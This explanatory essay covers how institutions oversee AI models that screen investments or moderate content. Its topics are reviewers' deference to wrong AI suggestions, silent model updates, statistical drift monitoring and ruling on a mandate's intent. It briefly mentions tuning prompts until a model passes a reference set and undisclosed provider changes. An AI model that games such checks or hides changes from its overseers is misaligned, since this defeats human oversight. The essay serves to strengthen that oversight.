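Institutions often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes, but a wrong recommendation can worsen the reviewer's own judgment. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

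| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions and their error rate, so the figures don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

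Later experiments found similar deference in other kinds of work. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only an AI's label were wrong on 66% of the questions where the label was wrong, and members of the public on about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on those questions. Showing the AI's reasoning or highlighting the relevant text didn't eliminate the deference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review of medical research, adds that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. Conduct-based criteria often require reviewers to check claims about distant factories, so deference may be worst in the cases that need the most judgment.

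Review can still be worthwhile. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court files against legal requirements with the help of AI recommendations. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit, so no opposing party points out errors. The reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. However, the AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, so the result may not hold for a weaker model.

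*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for deference to AI into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. The results so far favour the first group. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which a model was unsure. Showing them only the evidence that the model had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right. It did no detectable harm where the model was wrong, with accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. None of the other kinds of assistance improved accuracy where the model was right without reducing it where the model was wrong.

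Splitting the question into smaller parts may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers helped them only when the model was right. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer didn't have this problem. A fund could ask an analyst whether Marrow bought from the factory in the past year and whether the report describes forced labour, without revealing that the model recommended excluding Marrow.

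There is only weak evidence that having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer is an effective safeguard. *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned clinicians to see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who formed their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not significant. The average scores also don't show how clinicians did when the AI was wrong, which is when the order should matter most.

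Warnings are easy to give and may help people avoid repeating an AI's errors in their own later decisions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, then continued without it. A warning reduced how much they carried over the AI's errors. Analysts who have worked with a model for years may also have learned its mistakes, so an ethics council that plans to use their judgment to check the model should worry about this.

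Having reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict improves the record, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. The fund would have the analyst's initial verdict on Marrow, the model's verdict and the final decision, so it could count how often analysts changed their minds and in which direction. If it records only approvals, a reviewer who agrees with the model 99% of the time could be checking an excellent model or not checking at all. The fund can find out which by adding a few cases with verdicts it knows are wrong, without telling reviewers.

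## Detecting drift from the mandate's intent

Even a careful reviewer can miss drift when looking at one case at a time. Suppose a fund's model flagged 40 of 1,000 companies last year and flags 55 this year. Each of the 55 flags may look reasonable on its own, but the fund would still want to know why the number rose.

### Four causes of a change in verdicts

The model may have changed because its developer released a new version or someone at the fund edited the prompt. The cases may have changed, for example because war broke out where many of the companies operate. The people who check the model's work may have started to read the rule differently. Or the body responsible for the mandate may have amended it, as happened in Norway in 2025.

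Only an amendment is an authorised change in what the mandate requires. New facts should lead to new verdicts, but the fund is still applying the same rules in the same way. A change in the model or in how reviewers read the rules can cause drift.

To tell the causes apart, the fund can keep a set of old cases, each with the facts as they stood when people decided it. It can then have the model and the reviewers decide the cases again.

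| Cause | Model's verdicts on the old cases | People's verdicts on the old cases, decided again blind | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model updated | Change | Stay the same | No amendment |
| Cases changed | Stay the same | Stay the same | No amendment |
| Reviewers' reading shifted | Stay the same | Change | No amendment |
| Mandate amended | Change once the model has the new text | Change | Dated decision |

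An amendment should change only the verdicts that depend on the amended clause. When Lu and colleagues revised the policy in their CaseLaw test, the correct label stayed the same for four fifths of the posts, so the amendment wouldn't explain a changed verdict on any of those.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses fixed cases in this way to monitor chatbots and similar products. A judge model scores the product's answers, and when the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. To tell which, the judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. A worse product can't affect those answers, so a change in their scores points to the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter prompt was harder to diagnose because it also set off the alarm for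 the product, but the method still got 110 of 120 runs right at one setting.

Two causes can also coincide, as when a fund installs a new model in the month a war begins. If the old model is still available, the fund can run both models on both the old and the new files. Any difference between the two models' results on the same files is due to the update. Rhodes and Singer made a similar comparison when they had other judges score stored answers.

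### How much verdicts change when a model is updated

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept their prompts fixed and changed only the model. Each model rated from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact matches from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. With a prompt that graded each passage against a list of questions, the same update raised exact matches from 39% to 45% on the first dataset and from 50% to 51% on the second. An institution therefore can't rely on general reports that a new version is better, because the effect may depend on the institution's prompt.

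An update can make a model more accurate on average and still turn some correct ratings wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched people more often than version 3.1 did, yet with the simple prompt 5.7% of ratings went from right to wrong. For the move to GPT-5 Mini, the figure was 28%. The paper describes these percentages as shares of the ratings that were right before, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all ratings. Small updates can cause far fewer of these errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of ratings went from right to wrong.

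Newer versions of a model can judge more leniently than older ones, contrary to a common assumption. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so no single adjustment could restore its old scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each, so someone who read only the justifications would probably not have noticed a problem.

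In Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five version changes shifted the average grade that models gave to the same Brazilian school essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than its predecessor. A model's correlation with human grades would not reveal such a shift, because it stays the same when every grade the model gives falls by the same amount. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human grades, although their average grades differed by up to 219 points.

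*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four datasets and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons. However, equal numbers of gains and losses would also have produced that result.

None of these studies used an ethics mandate, and most of the tasks involved grades, which may be less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. The changes may therefore differ in size when models screen companies. But nobody could have predicted from the version numbers whether a model would become stricter or more lenient, so an institution has to measure the change on its own cases.

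### Updates that nobody announces

An institution can test an update only if it knows that one has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer names for particular versions, and five document how customers can pin one. More general names can point to different models over time. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

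Pinning a version helps, but the customer still has to trust the provider. None of the nine providers published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety evaluations. A model's behaviour can also depend on where an institution buys access. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

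Outsiders can detect some of these changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour and recorded the probabilities each service gave for the next word. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

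*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects model changes from the text of the answers alone, because only about 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned next-word probabilities. The method searches for prompts where two possible next words are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

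These methods cost well under a dollar a year per service at typical prices, so they can run all the time. But an alarm might mean a new model or only new hardware, and it doesn't show whether any verdict has changed. The best use of an alarm is as a signal to rerun the old cases.

### When reviewers revise their criteria

Human reviewers' standards are less stable than would be ideal for a scheme based on their verdicts. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) explains that people often discover and revise their criteria while looking at a model's outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift".

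*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people who rated models' answers on set criteria over several rounds. Some confused correctness with depth, or judged credibility by the number of sources rather than whether they were genuine or relevant. Raters also seemed to use different methods in similar situations. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

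A moderator who meets a kind of post that the policy's writers didn't foresee may be right to refine the rule. But other moderators may refine it differently, and the institution may never learn that its rule now means something else.

Reviewers may also drift towards the model. If an analyst agrees with the model more often than last year, the model may have improved, or the analyst may have adopted its tendencies. Having the analyst decide old cases again, without seeing the model's verdict or their own earlier one, can help show which. This works best with cases the analyst no longer remembers.

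### A monitoring scheme

An institution could combine these checks as follows:

1. Build a reference set of cases that people decided carefully, with the facts, the mandate text and the reasons as they stood at the time. Include every clause, companies that the committee investigated and cleared, and plenty of close calls.
2. Run the current model on the set several times to see how many verdicts change by chance.
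3. Rerun the set before every update goes live, and also on a schedule in case the provider changes something without notice.
4. Regularly draw random cases from the model's current work, including ones it cleared, and have people decide them without seeing its verdicts.
5. Mix some old reference cases into that sample to check whether people still decide them the same way.
6. Track the share of cases that the model flags, and investigate when it leaves its normal range.
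7. Give the committee the cases where the wording and purpose of a rule point to different verdicts.
8. After an amendment, have people decide the affected reference cases again, and keep the old version of the set.

The reference set has to resemble the cases the model will handle. Zhang and Yang first compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 48 selected proposals and found that 12.5% of decisions at the cut-off changed, but on a larger pool 33% did. Engineers also shouldn't see the whole set, because they could adjust the prompt until the model passes without improving it on other cases.

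For the flag rate in step 6, quality engineers use control limits, usually three standard errors either side of the average:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual flag rate and n is the number of cases in each sample. If a platform's model normally flags 3% of posts and the platform samples 2,000 a day, the limits are about 1.9% and 4.1%. Even if nothing had changed, the rate would fall outside these limits about once a year. The formula assumes a new random sample each time, so its limits would be too wide for a fund that screens the same companies every quarter. Such a fund should base its limits on how much its flag rate varied in the past.

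Any of the four causes could push the flag rate outside the limits, but the rate could also stay within them if changes cancel each other out.

Checking too often causes false alarms. When Li reran a standard test with a 5% error rate after every new observation, as many companies do, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case is rescored, bets that the judge has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

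In Step 7, the institution checks for changes that an accuracy figure may miss. For example, a model could start excusing the visitor in brand-new shoes while still getting every ordinary case right. Once the institution has found such cases by comparing narrow and broad readings, it can check whether the model's default verdicts on them change after an update.

### Testing an update on 400 reference cases

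Suppose a fund has 400 reference cases and its current model gets 368 right, or 92%. After an update, 26 of the right verdicts become wrong and 10 of the wrong ones become right. The new model gets 352 right, or 88%.

McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare model versions, asks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 364 cases where nothing changed. If the two versions were equally accurate, the other 36 should split about evenly between gains and losses. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

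(b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 10)² / 36 ≈ 7.1

The probability of a value this high occurring by chance is about 0.008, or about 0.011 by an exact calculation, which is safer with small numbers. The update has therefore probably made the model worse on cases like these.

Using the same cases for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the fund had tested each version on a different set of 400 cases and got 92% and 88%, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance would have been about 0.06, and the fund might have dismissed it. With only 100 shared cases and the same proportions, the fund would expect six or seven losses and two or three gains, too few to rule out chance.

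Fewer cases may be enough to detect drift in graded scores. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading the same 20 essays would have caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

McNemar's test measures only whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. If the update had produced 26 losses and 26 gains, the statistic would be zero, although 52 companies would have different verdicts. The fund should therefore also compare the total number of changes with the number it gets from running the same model twice. At the 1.2% flip rate from the earlier screening example, it would expect about five changes among 400 cases, so even 36 changes are far too many to be run-to-run variation.

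The type of error also matters. If the new model cleared a breach in most of the 26 wrong verdicts, the fund would keep companies it should exclude.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each pattern. If a model has become uniformly stricter or more lenient, the institution can adjust its threshold. If the model now ranks the cases differently, no threshold will restore the old verdicts, and the institution has to judge the cases again or keep the old version. If the model gives nearly everything the same score, the institution shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs between these patterns after seeing some of their data, so an institution should treat them as a starting point.

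### How many breaches the model could be missing

A reference set can't show how many breaches the model is missing among the companies the fund holds today. To estimate that, people have to investigate a random sample of the companies the model cleared.

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 cleared companies and find no breach. If 1% of all cleared companies were in breach, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The 95% upper bound on the share of cleared companies in breach is therefore about 1%. When a sample contains no breaches, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of companies checked.

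In a portfolio of 7,200 companies, 1% is about 70 companies. Norway's Council on Ethics recommended 17 exclusions in all of 2025, so the model could miss four times that number even if people found no breaches in the sample. If they found one breach among the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, or more than 110 companies.

Lowering the bound to seven companies would take more than 2,000 investigations, which is unrealistic when a single conduct case can take months. The fund could check a larger share of the companies in high-risk countries and industries and calculate a separate bound for each group. The calculation also assumes that people would recognise every breach in the sample, which is doubtful where nobody can safely report on working conditions.

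### Correcting an estimated error rate with a few human labels

Errors in content moderation are often common enough to estimate more precisely. Suppose a platform wants to know how often its moderation model is wrong. People can check only a few hundred verdicts. A second model can check thousands, but it also makes mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People and the second model both check a small random sample, and the difference between their results corrects the second model's estimate from the large one. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for yes-or-no judgments, the calculation is:

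corrected rate = model's rate in the large sample − (model's rate in the small sample − people's rate in the small sample)

Suppose the second model checks 10,000 verdicts and marks 6% as wrong. It then checks another 200, which people also check. It marks 14 of these as wrong (7%), while people mark 20 (10%). The second model is missing errors, so we add the 3-point difference to its original 6% to get a corrected rate of 9%.

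If people and the second model both mark the same 12 verdicts as wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 10% with a margin of 4.2 points. The second model makes the estimate more precise, even though its own figure of 6% was much too low.

The gain disappears if the second model often disagrees with people about individual verdicts, even when its average is right. To address this, a refinement called PPI++ gives the second model's results less weight when they are less useful. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone when there is enough data. But the basic method can perform poorly with very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. That minimum is still low for rare errors, since at an error rate of 9%, a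 random sample of 15 would contain no errors about a quarter of the time.

For the same reason, the method doesn't help the fund much in looking for missed breaches. If human reviewers find no breaches among 300 companies, the fund has no examples for estimating how many the second model overlooks. The correction also always treats the reviewers' verdicts as the truth, so if their judgment has drifted, the corrected figure will reflect that drift.

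### What a reference set can't detect

A model can pass every rerun of the reference set and still drift from the mandate's purpose, because the set contains only past rulings. Rerunning the set can reveal when the model departs from those rulings, but not when the world has changed so much that following them no longer serves that purpose.

Suppose a fund excludes tobacco producers, and all the tobacco companies in its reference set make cigarettes. One of them moves its whole business to pouches that contain nicotine but no tobacco. Read literally, the clause no longer covers the company. The company should stay excluded if the clause was meant to stop the fund from profiting from nicotine addiction, but perhaps not if it was meant only to address the harm from tobacco. The model's perfect score on cigarette makers doesn't show which purpose was intended.

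A model and its reviewers can apply a precise threshold correctly and still get a result that doesn't serve the threshold's purpose. Under Norway's coal criterion, a mining company that gets 35% of its income from thermal coal is over the 30% limit. If the coal price halves and the company's other income stays the same, the share falls to about 21%. Unless the company exceeds the separate limit on tonnage, it no longer meets the criterion, although it mines as much coal as before.

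Fresh random cases can reveal such problems, but only if the people deciding them can report that a correct verdict seems to defeat the rule's purpose. They couldn't report this on a form that offers only "breach" and "no breach". The institution can also flag cases unlike any in its reference set, much as CaseLaw sends posts without a close precedent to a person.

### Who could rule on intent

Somebody then has to decide what the mandate was meant to do. The body that adopted it has the clearest authority, but a parliament or company board can't rule on hundreds of cases a year. The people who drafted it may remember what they intended, but they usually have no power to bind the institution, and their memories may change. The preparatory works they wrote at the time are better evidence than their memories.

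A committee that applies the mandate knows the cases best, but it would be judging its own drift. Norway's Council, for instance, applies the criterion on weapons sales more narrowly than it is written. The drafters may have wanted exactly this narrower reading, but the Council can't prove that by applying it consistently. An outside reviewer such as Meta's Oversight Board is more independent, but it may apply standards from outside the mandate.

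A sensible arrangement would probably have the committee decide ordinary cases and send the adopting body a short list each year of questions about the mandate's purpose, with the arguments on each side. The adopting body would answer in writing, and its answers would go into the mandate's records and the reference set. Norway used roughly this process to settle how to treat submarine makers.

A mandate may have no single intent, because members of a parliament can vote for the same words for different reasons. One may want to exclude tobacco producers because smoking kills, another because the investment embarrasses the country, and a third as part of a bargain over something else. The Graver and Mestad committees read "contributes" differently, and parliament endorsed both readings. A textualist would argue that the legislators agreed only on the words, so drift can only be measured against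 those words.

Much of this is right, and it rules out any test that treats "the intent" as known and compares a model with it. But monitoring can work without one true intent, provided that a body with recognised authority chooses a reading and publicly takes responsibility for it. If a parliament decides that nicotine pouches fall under the tobacco clause, the fund has a standard from that date, and people who disagree know to direct their objections to the parliament.

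With this solution, the fund can detect departures from what the responsible body has decided, but not that body's own departure from the reasons it gave when it adopted the mandate. Voters, fund members or users have to object to that themselves. The body may also refuse to answer a question about a vague clause, because such clauses are sometimes compromises that nobody wants to reopen. The fund still has to hold or sell the shares, but it should record the question as open so that nobody later adds the verdict to the reference set as a settled case.
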